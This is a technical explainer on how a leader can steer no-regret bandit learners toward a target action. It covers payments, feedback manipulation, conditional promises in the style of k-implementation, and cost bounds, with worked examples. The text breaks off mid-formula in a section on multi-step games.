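# Steering Learning Agents: How a Leader Can Push No-Regret Followers Toward a Chosen Action

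## The leader, the learning followers and what counts as success

A learning agent faces the same choice repeatedly and picks each time based on the rewards from its earlier picks. Sellers and advertisers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already leave repeated decisions to algorithms, as Hartline notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a review for economists. Anyone who deals with a learning agent for long enough can try to shape what it learns. Research on steering examines when a leader can get one or more learning agents, called followers, to settle on an action the leader chooses, and what that costs. The work is spread across game theory, auction design and computer security, where the leader is also called the optimizer, principal, mediator or attacker.

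Suppose a follower chooses among three actions in every round. Actions A, B and C are worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 per round to it, but it does not know these values at the start. The leader wants it to play the target action, B. Without the leader's influence, a competent learner ends up on A, so the leader has to make up the difference of 0.1 per round. How hard this is, and whether it is possible at all, depends largely on how the follower learns.

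### Bandits and regret

The follower's task is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version that Slivkins (2019) presents in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, there are K actions and T rounds. In each round the follower picks one action and observes only that action's reward, a number between 0 and 1. This is called bandit feedback. An investor who buys one stock in the morning and reads all the closing prices in the evening has full feedback, because the prices also show what the other stocks would have earned.

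Each action's rewards can come from a fixed distribution, so action A might have an average reward of 0.6 in every round. Rewards can also follow an arbitrary sequence, as if an adversary had chosen them to mislead the follower.

Regret measures how well the follower does. It is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all T rounds and what the follower did earn:

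$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{i,t}-r_{i_t,t}\right)$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of action i in round t and $i_t$ is the action that the follower played. If the three actions always pay exactly 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, a follower that plays B for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100, and one that plays C has a regret of 300. A learning rule is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero. The total may still grow without limit.

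*Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) shows that, with fixed distributions, expected regret equals the expected number of times the follower plays each inferior action multiplied by that action's shortfall, summed over those actions. A follower with a regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds can therefore have played B in at most 2,000 of them. As T grows, the share of rounds in which a no-regret follower plays B approaches zero unless the leader intervenes.

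Swap regret is stricter. It asks how much the follower would have gained by going back over its record and replacing every use of one action with another, and it allows a different replacement for each action. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, write it as

$$\text{SwapRegret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\right)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all rules that assign a replacement to each action. A case with changing rewards separates the two measures:

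| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Follower plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A |
| Rounds 51–100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | B |

The follower earns 30 and then 25, for a total of 55. Playing only C would also have earned 55, and playing only A or only B would have earned 35, so its regret is zero. But it would have earned 10 more by playing C each time it played B, so its swap regret is 10. Followers with low swap regret are harder to exploit, and a leader's gain from them has a firm limit.

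### Four kinds of follower

An **epsilon-greedy** follower keeps the average reward of each action it has tried. With probability 1 − ε it plays the action with the highest average, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all K actions. The top action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other action has probability ε/K, which is how *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) states the rule.

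Suppose ε is 0.1 and the follower has tried actions A, B and C once each, for rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. In round 4 it plays A with probability 0.933, and B and C with probability 0.033 each. If rewards have no noise, these probabilities stay the same in rounds 5, 6 and 7. With noise, the first rewards can mislead the follower. If A happens to return 0 on its first trial and B returns 1, the follower plays mostly B until random trials raise A's average or low rewards bring B's down.

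Constant exploration adds about 0.013 per round to this follower's regret, so its regret grows in proportion to T and it is not no-regret. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t reduces regret to the order of ln T. Their version requires a known lower bound on the difference between the best and second-best actions. In practice people often keep ε constant anyway. The random rounds help a leader, because the follower can't learn about a bonus attached to B until it plays B. At ε = 0.1 it plays B by chance about once in thirty rounds.

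**UCB1.** The upper confidence bound rule explores without any randomness. After playing every action once, the follower computes an index for each,

$$\text{index}_j(t)=\hat\mu_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_j}}$$

and plays the action with the highest. Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the average reward of action j so far and $N_j$ is the number of times the follower has played it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It rises slowly while an action waits and drops whenever the follower plays that action. With noiseless rewards the first rounds after the initial trials go as follows:

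| Round | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Follower plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 1.97 | A |
| 5 | 1.87 | 2.29 | 2.09 | B |
| 6 | 1.94 | 1.84 | 2.19 | C |
| 7 | 1.99 | 1.89 | 1.69 | A |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 1.74 | B |
| 9 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.78 | A |

At this stage the bonus is larger than the rewards, so the follower plays even C. Later its choices depend mainly on the averages. The bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1 limits expected regret in this example to about 1,475 after a million rounds, compared with 100,000 for playing B throughout. The follower would play B in roughly one per cent of rounds at most. A leader who knows the follower's counts and averages can also calculate its next move exactly.

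**Multiplicative weights and EXP3.** A multiplicative-weights follower has full feedback. It starts every action with a weight of 1 and draws an action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where r is the reward that action earned, or would have earned, and η is a learning rate. With η = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C start at one third each, then move to 0.356, 0.338 and 0.306 in round 2 and 0.378, 0.342 and 0.280 in round 3. By round 11 they are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and after 100 rounds A has more than 99 per cent. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their total rewards, so the follower's behaviour is easy to forecast on average, though not in any single round. Careful versions learn far more slowly. For 10,000 rounds, Hartline derives a learning rate of about 0.01.

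EXP3 adapts the same idea to bandit feedback. Its name is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", and it comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The follower mixes its weights with a uniform share γ:

$$p_i=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\gamma}{K}$$

The algorithm draws an action, divides the reward by the probability of drawing that action to get an estimate $\hat r$, and multiplies the action's weight by $e^{\gamma \hat r/K}$. The other weights do not change. The division compensates for how rarely some actions are drawn, so the estimates are correct on average.

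With γ = 0.3, each of the three actions has probability one third in round 1. Suppose the follower draws B and receives 0.5. It divides the reward by B's probability to get an estimate of 1.5, which raises B's weight to 1.16. In round 2, B has probability 0.357 and the other two have 0.321 each. If the follower now draws A and receives 0.6, the estimate for A is 1.87, and the round 3 probabilities are 0.351 for A, 0.342 for B and 0.308 for the third action. Because the follower divides by the probability, a good reward on a rarely drawn action shifts its choices more than the same reward on a common one.

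Over 10,000 rounds with three actions, the proven upper bound on expected regret is about 210 for multiplicative weights, which uses the payoffs of all actions, and about 478 for EXP3, which uses only the payoff of the action played.

**Mean-based learners.** This is a property that many rules share, and Braverman and colleagues introduced it in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), a study of auctions. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total that action i would have earned if the follower had played it in each of the first t rounds. A rule is γ-mean-based if

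$$\sigma_{i,t}<\sigma_{j,t}-\gamma T \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\text{follower plays } i \text{ in round } t]\le\gamma$$

and it is mean-based if γ goes to zero as T grows. An action whose total is clearly behind almost never gets played.

If T is 1,000 and γ is 0.02, an action is "clearly behind" when it trails by more than 20. After 100 rounds, the totals for A, B and C are 60, 50 and 30. C trails by 30, so the follower may play it with a probability of at most 2 per cent. B trails by only 10 and faces no restriction until shortly after round 200. If a leader raises B's reward to 0.7 after round 500, B starts 50 behind and gains 0.1 per round. The follower must still keep B's probability at or below 2 per cent until about round 800, and B catches up only in round 1,000, when the game ends. Because past rewards still affect a mean-based follower's choices, they can hurt a leader who starts late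 or help one who has built up a good record for the target early.

Multiplicative weights and common variants of EXP3 are mean-based. Epsilon-greedy can be too, if it explores enough to keep its estimates close to the true totals. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) proves the property for both epsilon-greedy and EXP3 when exploration decays at a rate of about $t^{-1/4}$. The guarantee does not cover the faster rate of about $t^{-1/2}$. The drawback of the slower schedule is that the follower plays randomly in on the order of $T^{3/4}$ rounds.

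### Fixed rewards and rigged ones

UCB1 is no-regret when each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but not when an adversary sets them, because it is deterministic. The argument applies to every deterministic rule, and Belmega and colleagues attribute it to the information theorist Thomas Cover. An adversary who knows the rule can predict the follower's next choice, give that action a reward of 0 and give all the others 1. After T rounds the follower has earned nothing. There is some action that the follower chose in at most half of the rounds, and playing it every time would have earned at least T/2, so the regret is at least T/2.

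A milder version fits the running example. A still gives a reward of 0.6 and C gives 0.3, but B gives 0 whenever UCB1 is about to play it and 1 in every other round. The follower only ever sees B give 0, so it plays B less and less often and settles on A. Always playing B would have brought nearly 1 per round, so the follower's regret approaches 0.4T. UCB1 also fails the mean-based test here, because B's true total is far above A's, while B's total in the follower's own record is below A's.

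Enough randomness removes the weakness. The adversary may know the probabilities a multiplicative-weights or EXP3 follower uses, but it cannot know which action the follower will draw, and both rules keep regret to the order of √T on arbitrary sequences. Epsilon-greedy explores too little for this protection. The adversary can set the reward of the action it currently favours to 0, and the occasional random rounds are too few to keep the follower's regret low.

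| Rule | How it explores | Rewards it observes | No-regret with fixed distributions | No-regret against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Occasional random rounds | Own action only | Yes, if ε shrinks at a suitable rate | No |
| UCB1 | Bonus for rarely tried actions | Own action only | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative weights | Random draw by weight | All actions | Yes | Yes |
| EXP3 | Random draw by weight, plus a uniform share | Own action only | Yes | Yes |

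This matters whenever the leader's behaviour changes the rewards over time, even if the leader is not hostile. If the leader adds 0.15 to B in every round, the follower faces fixed averages of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.3, and UCB1's guarantee still holds. Auer and colleagues remark that their proof needs only that each action's expected reward stay the same regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. That condition fails once the leader varies its payments or play in response to those rounds. A theorem that assumes only "no-regret followers" then applies to EXP3, but UCB1 needs a separate analysis.

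### Best response and the Stackelberg value

In many settings the leader is itself a player in a game, and its moves affect what the follower earns. The usual benchmark comes from a follower that does not learn at all. Such a follower knows the payoffs, observes the mixed strategy to which the leader has committed (a set of probabilities over the leader's moves), and plays a best response, meaning an action with the highest expected payoff against that strategy. In the following game the leader's payoff stands first:

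| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up earns the leader 1 more than the alternative, whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to Up is Left, which gives the leader 2. (Up, Left) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

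Commitment does better. If the leader plays Down with probability q, Left brings the follower 1 − q and Right brings it q, so Right is a best response once q reaches one half. The leader then earns 4 − q, which is highest at q = ½, where it equals 3.5. That is the Stackelberg value of the game: the most a leader can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy to which the follower best-responds. In symbols,

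$$V=\max_{x}\;\max_{j\in BR(x)} U_L(x,j)$$

with x the leader's mixed strategy, BR(x) the follower's best responses to it and $U_L$ the leader's payoff.

At q = ½ the follower is indifferent, and the definition breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Real learners can't be relied on to do the same, so a careful leader plays Down with probability 0.51. This lowers the leader's payoff to 3.49 but makes Right better for the follower by 0.02. The amount by which the target action beats every alternative is called the margin. A smaller margin reduces the leader's payoff less, but a learner takes longer to detect it.

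Unlike a best responder, which reacts only to what the leader is doing now, a learner chooses based on everything it has experienced. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) bases its analysis of UCB followers on this difference. Suppose the leader in the game above plays Down for a long time and then switches to Up. A best responder moves to Left at once, but a learner with a long record of good results from Right may keep playing Right for a while. In each of those rounds the leader earns 4, which is more than the Stackelberg value.

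### How a leader can exert influence

Payments are the most direct of the leader's four means. The leader adds money to the follower's reward when the follower plays the target action. An extra 0.15 for playing B raises its reward to 0.65, which is 0.05 more than the reward for A. In a game with several followers, the payment to one can also depend on what the others did.

A leader who controls the channel between the environment and the follower can alter the rewards that the follower observes. If the leader shows 0.4 each time A yields 0.6, B appears better by 0.1, although A's true reward is unchanged. A leader who steers with payments must pay whenever the follower chooses B as intended, while one who falsifies A's reward only has to act in the rounds when the follower strays to A. Most studies of attacks on bandit algorithms consider this setup, with an outsider who corrupts the feedback.

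When the follower's reward depends on what the leader does, the leader can also influence the follower through its own moves. Suppose B gives the follower 0.8 when the leader acts generously and 0.2 when it does not. If the leader has been generous half of the time, B averages 0.5, as before. Being generous in 70 per cent of rounds raises that average to 0.62, which puts B ahead of A. Kocabay and colleagues distinguish this from corrupted feedback because every reward here is genuine and comes from legal play. The leader's loss is whatever reward it forgoes by being generous.

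The leader can also send recommendations or information. A follower that has learned that A yields more will not keep playing B just because the leader tells it to, but a recommendation can work if the leader knows something the follower does not. Suppose B yields 0.9 on half of the days and 0.1 on the others, and only the leader can tell which days are which. If the leader recommends B only on the good days, a follower that tries the advice finds that it yields 0.9, compared with 0.6 for A, and has reason to keep following it.

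### Two tests of success

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, judge a steering method by what the followers do and by what the leader spends. They measure the followers' behaviour by the directness gap. With a single follower, they calculate the gap by taking the absolute difference between the share of rounds in which the follower played each action and the share the leader wanted, then adding these differences. If the follower played A, B and C in 5, 93 and 2 per cent of rounds and the leader wanted B in every round, the gap is 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.14. Steering succeeds if the gap goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

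The gap is an average over the whole history, so a thousand bad rounds at the start do not matter in the long run, and neither do later lapses if they become rare enough. A low gap also does not guarantee that the follower will play B in the next round. In games with several steps, the gap measures only outcomes that occurred, not what followers would have done at points they never reached.

A limit on each payment does not limit the sum of all payments. A flat 0.15 per round for B comes to 1,500 over 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to T. A scheme whose total grows like 2√T spends 200 over 10,000 rounds and 2,000 over a million. Its total also has no ceiling, but its average falls from 0.02 to 0.002 per round. Zhang and colleagues require the average payment to approach zero in this way, which is possible when the target is already an equilibrium of the followers' game. B in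 the running example is not an equilibrium because A's payoff is 0.1 higher, and a leader who relies on payments alone has to cover that difference for as long as it wants B. The total includes only payments the leader actually makes, so a large reward offered for something that never happens adds nothing to it.

A leader who steers through its own moves may make no payments, so the natural measure of success is its total earnings compared with T times the Stackelberg value. Hartline calls a learning rule manipulable if, in some game, a leader can keep earning more per round than the Stackelberg value, by an amount that does not shrink toward zero as the rounds go on. The directness gap alone does not show whether steering was worthwhile. If B is worth 0.1 more per round to the leader than A, a payment of 0.15 per round can produce a nearly perfect gap and still leave the leader 0.05 worse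 off each round.

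## Paying followers to choose the target action

A leader with enough money can always get the target action by paying more for it than any alternative is worth. If the target is not an equilibrium, the leader has to keep paying for as long as it wants the target. If the target is an equilibrium, the leader can bring the average payment down toward zero by promising payments that depend on what other followers do.

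### One follower

In the running example the follower earns 0.6 from A, 0.5 from B and 0.3 from C, and the leader wants B. The leader can add money to any action but cannot take money away. Let $N_B$ and $N_C$ be the numbers of rounds in which the follower plays B and C, and let P be the total the leader pays. Over T rounds the follower earns

$$0.6\,T-0.1\,N_B-0.3\,N_C+P.$$

If it had played A throughout, it would have earned at least 0.6T, because payments are never negative. The difference between the two amounts cannot exceed its regret R, so

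$$P\;\ge\;0.1\,N_B+0.3\,N_C-R\;\ge\;0.1\,N_B-R.$$

To steer a single follower, the leader must pay in total at least the payoff gap between the follower's best action and the target, times the number of rounds the follower plays the target, minus the follower's regret. A no-regret follower's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so with a gap of 0.1, keeping it on the target costs at least about 0.1 per round over a long game. Over a million rounds with a regret of 2,000, the leader must pay at least 100,000 − 2,000 = 98,000 to keep the follower on the target every round.

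The inequality sets a minimum for the total payment but doesn't restrict when the leader pays. The leader can pay generously at first and then stop while the follower still relies on its old experience.

Suppose the leader pays 0.15 whenever the follower plays B, which gives B a margin of 0.05 over A. Each round on A adds 0.05 to the follower's regret, and each round on C adds 0.35. A regret of 2,000 therefore allows at most 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000 rounds away from B. The follower plays B in at least 96 per cent of rounds, the directness gap is at most 0.08, and the leader pays between 144,000 and 150,000. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, divide regret by the margin in the same way to bound deviations in a two-player investment game.

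A regret of 2,000 is reasonable for this example, since the proven upper bound on regret for multiplicative weights over a million rounds is about 2,100. The bound for EXP3 is about 4,800, which would allow up to 96,000 rounds away from B. An epsilon-greedy follower that keeps ε at 0.1 plays A or C at random in one round out of fifteen, however much the leader pays for B.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies followers that see the leader's offer before they choose and keep it separate from their estimates of what each action yields. The smallest payment that moves such a follower to B in a given round is the difference between its highest current estimate for any action and its current estimate for B. If lucky draws have put A's average at 0.7 and unlucky ones have put B's at 0.4, the leader has to offer more than 0.3, although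 the true gap is only 0.1.

### Promises that the leader need not pay

With several followers, the leader can make a payment to one of them depend on what the others do. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, illustrate this with two agents who each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A provider that serves both agents gives each of them half as much. The leader wants them to use different providers, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose Fast and the second agent 10 if both choose Slow. In the table, the first agent's payoff stands first and the promises appear as additions:

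| | Second agent: Fast | Second agent: Slow |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: Fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First agent: Slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Fast is now better for the first agent whatever the second one does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Slow is better for the second agent whatever the first one does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). So the first agent settles on Fast and the second on Slow, neither promise falls due, and the leader pays nothing. Promising any amount above 1 to the first agent and above 4 to the second would have the same effect as promising 10 to each.

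A k-implementation is a set of promises that leaves rational agents no reason to choose anything but the desired outcome and costs the leader at most k when they do. The agents only need to avoid dominated actions, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For a target z in which each agent i plays $z_i$, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible price is

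$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\Big(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is agent i's payoff and $z_{-i}$ is what the others do under the target. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by leaving the target alone. Putting both agents on Fast costs 2, because each would gain 1 by moving to Slow. Putting both on Slow costs 8, because each would gain 4 by moving to Fast. The price is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. For a lone follower the sum reduces to the gap, 0.1 in the running example, and there is no other follower whose behaviour could trigger a promise in place of a payment.

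The leader needs two things for this: it must observe the agents' choices, and they must believe that it will pay. Programs on a blockchain can supply the second by holding the money and releasing it automatically. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a use of this against SchellingCoin, a voting scheme that relies on people voting honestly because they expect others to do so. He credits the idea to Andrew Miller. In the version that *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) sets out, a voter earns P for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker who wants the vote to come out as 1 promises P + ε to everyone who votes 1 if the majority votes 0:

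| | Majority votes 0 | Majority votes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter votes 0 | P | 0 |
| Voter votes 1 | P + ε | P |

Voting 1 is better in both columns. If everyone reasons this way, the majority votes 1 and the attacker owes nothing. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems* classifies the attack as theoretical and lists counter-coordination as a defence. For example, 51 of 101 voters could agree to vote 0 while the other 50 vote 1 and collect P + ε each from the attacker. The agreement is fragile because any of the 51 could expect to earn more by voting 1, as long as the majority still voted 0.

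### Steering learners to an equilibrium

Rational agents can work out from the promises that the target is their best choice, but learning followers have to learn this from experience. While they try other actions, promises fall due and the leader has to pay them. Costless promises may also leave the target tied with another action when everyone else plays the target, and a follower can then play the other action indefinitely without regret.

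Zhang and colleagues solve the second problem with a small bonus α and show that the cost of the first is manageable. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the target d is an equilibrium in which each follower i plays one fixed action $d_i$. The leader pays follower i

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if every follower plays its target action}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ does but at least one other follower does not}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not.}\end{cases}$$

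For followers that randomise, with $x_i(d_i)$ as the probability that i plays its target action, the expected payment is

$$p_i(x)=x_i(d_i)\Big(\alpha+1-\prod_{j\ne i}x_j(d_j)\Big).$$

A coordination game shows what this does. Two followers each choose A or B. They earn 0.5 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, and the leader wants (B, B). With α = 0.1 the payoffs become:

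| | Follower 2 plays A | Follower 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 1 plays A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 + 1.1 |
| Follower 1 plays B | 0 + 1.1, 0 | 1 + 0.1, 1 + 0.1 |

A follower now gets 1.1 from B whatever the other follower does, and at most 0.5 from A. A flat payment of 0.6 for B would also make B the better action in every case, but the leader would have to pay it every round. Under the conditional scheme, the leader pays each follower only 0.1 per round once both have settled on B.

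Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any no-regret followers. Suppose there are n followers, each with regret at most R(T), where regret is divided by 1 plus the largest possible payment. Here that payment is 1 + α, which is at most 2, so a follower's regret before this division is at most 3R(T). Let ε = 4nR(T)/T. The proof goes as follows.

1. In every round, follower i's target action is better than each alternative by at least α. If all the others are on target, the target action is at least as good as any other because d is an equilibrium, and the bonus adds α. If someone else has strayed, the target action may be worse by up to 1, but the payment adds 1 + α.
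2. Let $\delta_i$ be the share of rounds in which follower i strays. Each of these rounds adds at least α to its regret, so $\alpha\,\delta_i\,T\le 3R(T)\le 4R(T)$. Dividing by αT gives $\delta_i\le \varepsilon/(n\alpha)$.
3. Adding this up over n followers, at least one of them strays in at most a share ε/α of the rounds.
4. Each such round takes weight away from the target outcome and gives it to another outcome. The directness gap counts both changes, so it is at most 2ε/α.
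5. The leader pays a follower at most α in every round, plus 1 in rounds when someone else has strayed. The average payment to each follower is therefore at most α + ε/α.
6. With α = √ε, both limits equal 2√ε.

If regret grows like √T, ε shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, so the directness gap and the average payment both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. For two followers with R(T) = √T, ε is 0.008 and the limit is about 0.18 after a million rounds. After 100 million rounds, ε is 0.0008 and the limit is about 0.057. These figures use the theorem's definition of ε. The published proof redefines ε as nR(T)/T, without the factor of 4, which would halve the limits to about 0.09 and 0.028. The smaller limits are correct if R(T) already measures regret in ordinary units.

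The bonus affects the two limits differently. For two followers and a million rounds:

| Bonus α | Limit on directness gap | Limit on average payment per follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Raising the bonus above 0.09 keeps the followers on target more reliably but costs the leader more. Lowering it below 0.09 weakens the guarantees on both reliability and cost, because followers can then stray more often without much regret, and each time one strays the leader owes the other more than 1.

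To set α, the leader must know the followers' game and an upper bound on their regret. It does not need to know their learning rules or see their probabilities, because it can base payments on the actions they play. But each follower's rewards change with what the others do, so the theorem covers multiplicative weights and EXP3 but not UCB1, whose regret guarantee assumes fixed reward distributions.

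### Why no fixed budget is enough

The average payment in this scheme goes to zero, but the limit on the total still grows, from about 180,000 per follower after a million rounds to about 5.7 million after 100 million. Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed sum is enough for every kind of no-regret follower, so a leader can't rely on setting aside a fixed sum to move the followers to a good equilibrium and then leaving them there.

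The proof uses the same coordination game, with (B, B) as the target. Suppose the leader can spend at most M in total, however long the game lasts. In each of the first M² rounds, two followers could play some equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. After that, they could play (A, A) whenever it is an equilibrium given the payments on offer, and otherwise choose a pair of actions for which the leader has to pay more than 0.5.

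Such a pair always exists in that case. If (A, A) is not an equilibrium, one follower would gain by switching to B while the other stays on A. The switch lowers that follower's payoff in the game itself from 0.5 to 0, so the leader must be offering it more than 0.5 for that outcome.

Each of these expensive rounds uses more than 0.5 units of the budget M, so there are fewer than 2M of them. The other rounds add nothing to the followers' regret, because in an equilibrium neither follower could have earned more with a different action. An expensive round adds at most 1, in the scaled units that Zhang and colleagues use, so total regret is below 2M. Expensive rounds begin only after round M², when M is less than √T, so regret never exceeds 2√T and both followers are no-regret. They play (A, A) in all but at most M² + 2M rounds. With a budget of 100 and a million rounds, they play it in all but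 at most 10,200 rounds.

If the number of rounds, T, is known in advance, the followers can skip the opening phase, and the same argument shows that no total payment up to √T is guaranteed to work. A leader with 1,000 to spend over a million rounds might get them to leave (A, A) in no more than 2,000 of those rounds. A total on the order of $T^{3/4}$ is enough, but the proofs don't settle the wide range between √T and that amount.

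The followers in this proof see the payments before they act and coordinate to resist the leader, which ordinary learning rules do not do. Two multiplicative-weights followers that start by playing both actions with equal probability would move to (B, B) without any payment, because at first B earns 0.5 on average and A earns only 0.25. The proof shows that no fixed budget is guaranteed to work if the leader relies on the no-regret property alone. A leader who knows more about how its followers learn may be able to spend much less.

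### Margin, horizon and the choice of target

**Margin.** For a lone follower, the best margin depends on how much the target is worth to the leader. Suppose that each round of B is worth 0.5 more to it than a round of A or C. With a million rounds and a regret of 2,000, the worst cases are:

| Payment for B | Margin | Most rounds away from B | Highest total payment | Lowest net gain for the leader |
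|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 200,000 | 110,000 | 312,000 |
| 0.13 | 0.03 | 66,667 | 130,000 | 345,333 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 150,000 | 336,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 294,000 |

If w is what the leader gains per round after covering the follower's gap, here 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, its guaranteed gain with a margin m is (w − m)(T − R/m). This is highest at

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{wR}{T}},$$

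or about 0.028 in the example. The payment bound for one follower also implies that no scheme can bring the leader more than 402,000, so the guarantee of about 345,000 is within 15 per cent of the ceiling.

When R grows like √T, the best margin shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. The leader still pays 0.1 per round to cover the gap, but the extra payment per round becomes negligible. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, which studies large populations of followers, similarly compares total payments with those of a baseline scheme that makes the target an equilibrium. It proves that the excess grows more slowly than T.

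The guarantee improves at a rate of only $T^{-1/4}$, so a leader needs 10,000 times as many rounds to cut the bounds on the directness gap and the average payment to a tenth. For two followers with a regret of √T, reducing both bounds to 0.01 takes about 100 billion rounds, which is feasible for automated bidding systems but not for people who interact weekly. In shorter interactions, the leader should expect to pay a noticeable amount per round even if its target is an equilibrium.

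A leader who doesn't know when the interaction will end can let the bonus shrink over time in proportion to $t^{-1/4}$. Every earlier bonus is then at least as large as the current one, so the limit on straying still holds, and the leader spends about a third more on bonuses than if it had known the horizon. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) achieve nearly the same $T^{-1/4}$ rate for the directness gap in games with several steps, even if the leader doesn't initially know the followers' payoffs. Their limit on average payments shrinks much more slowly, at about $T^{-1/8}$.

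Whether the target is an equilibrium matters most over long horizons. If it is not, the argument for a lone follower applies to each member of a group. When the others are nearly always on target, a follower that could gain g per round by leaving must receive about g per round to stay. The sum of these payments over the group is Monderer and Tennenholtz's price k(z), which the leader now has to pay in every round. In the example with two service providers, keeping both agents on Fast costs 2 per round for as long as the leader wants them there, while the average cost of keeping them on different providers can go to zero. If having both on Fast is worth only 1 more per round to the leader, it should keep them on different providers instead.

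In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generalize this comparison. They let payments grow in proportion to T and look for the target and payments that leave the leader with the most after paying the followers. For every game, they construct no-regret followers against which no leader can do better than this in the long run, even if it knows all the payoffs. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that in some games with a hidden state, the leader needs constant average payments to reach a target that is not an equilibrium, even if it also sends the followers signals about the state.

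## Several followers and games with several steps

The conditional payments described so far work when all followers choose at once and the leader sees every choice. In a card game or a negotiation, followers act in turn, and an early move can end the round before the others act. The leader may then never learn what they would have done, so it can't tell whether it owes a payment that depends on their behaviour.

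### A stag hunt with hidden moves

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. Zhang and colleagues use a version with three followers. Each round starts in one of four equally likely situations. In three of them, one follower hunts alone and gets 0.5 for Hare or 0 for Stag, while the other two get nothing. In the fourth, all three hunt together and move one after another, with the first mover chosen at random. If anyone chooses Hare, the hunt ends and all three get nothing. If all three choose Stag, each gets 1.

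When a follower's turn comes, it does not know whether it is hunting alone or in the group. The points in a game that a follower cannot tell apart when it has to act form an information set. Each follower here has only one information set, so its strategy is a choice between Stag and Hare, possibly at random. In larger games, a strategy specifies an action for every information set the follower has, including those that play never reaches.

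If everyone chooses Stag, each follower earns 1 in a quarter of the rounds, or 0.25 on average. A follower that switches to Hare earns 0.5 in the quarter of the rounds when it is alone, or 0.125 on average, so everyone choosing Stag is an equilibrium. Everyone choosing Hare is also an equilibrium, because each follower then earns 0.125 on average and would earn nothing if it alone switched to Stag. The leader wants everyone to choose Stag.

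Under full feedback, the leader sees every follower's complete strategy after each round. Under trajectory feedback, it sees only who moved, what they chose and how the round ended. If chance selects only follower 1 to move, the leader learns nothing about followers 2 and 3 in that round. The followers themselves can have bandit feedback in either case.

Without steering, the outcome can depend on where the followers start. Zhang and colleagues simulated multiplicative-weights followers in a two-player version from four starting points. Three runs ended in the worse equilibrium, and only the run that started close to the better equilibrium reached it.

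### Payments when the leader sees complete strategies

With full feedback, Zhang and colleagues have the leader pay follower i

$$p_i=\underbrace{\alpha\, d_i\cdot x_i}_{\text{bonus}}+\underbrace{u_i(x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})}_{\text{compensation}}-\underbrace{\min_{x_i'}\big[u_i(x_i',d_{-i})-u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\big]}_{\text{correction}}$$

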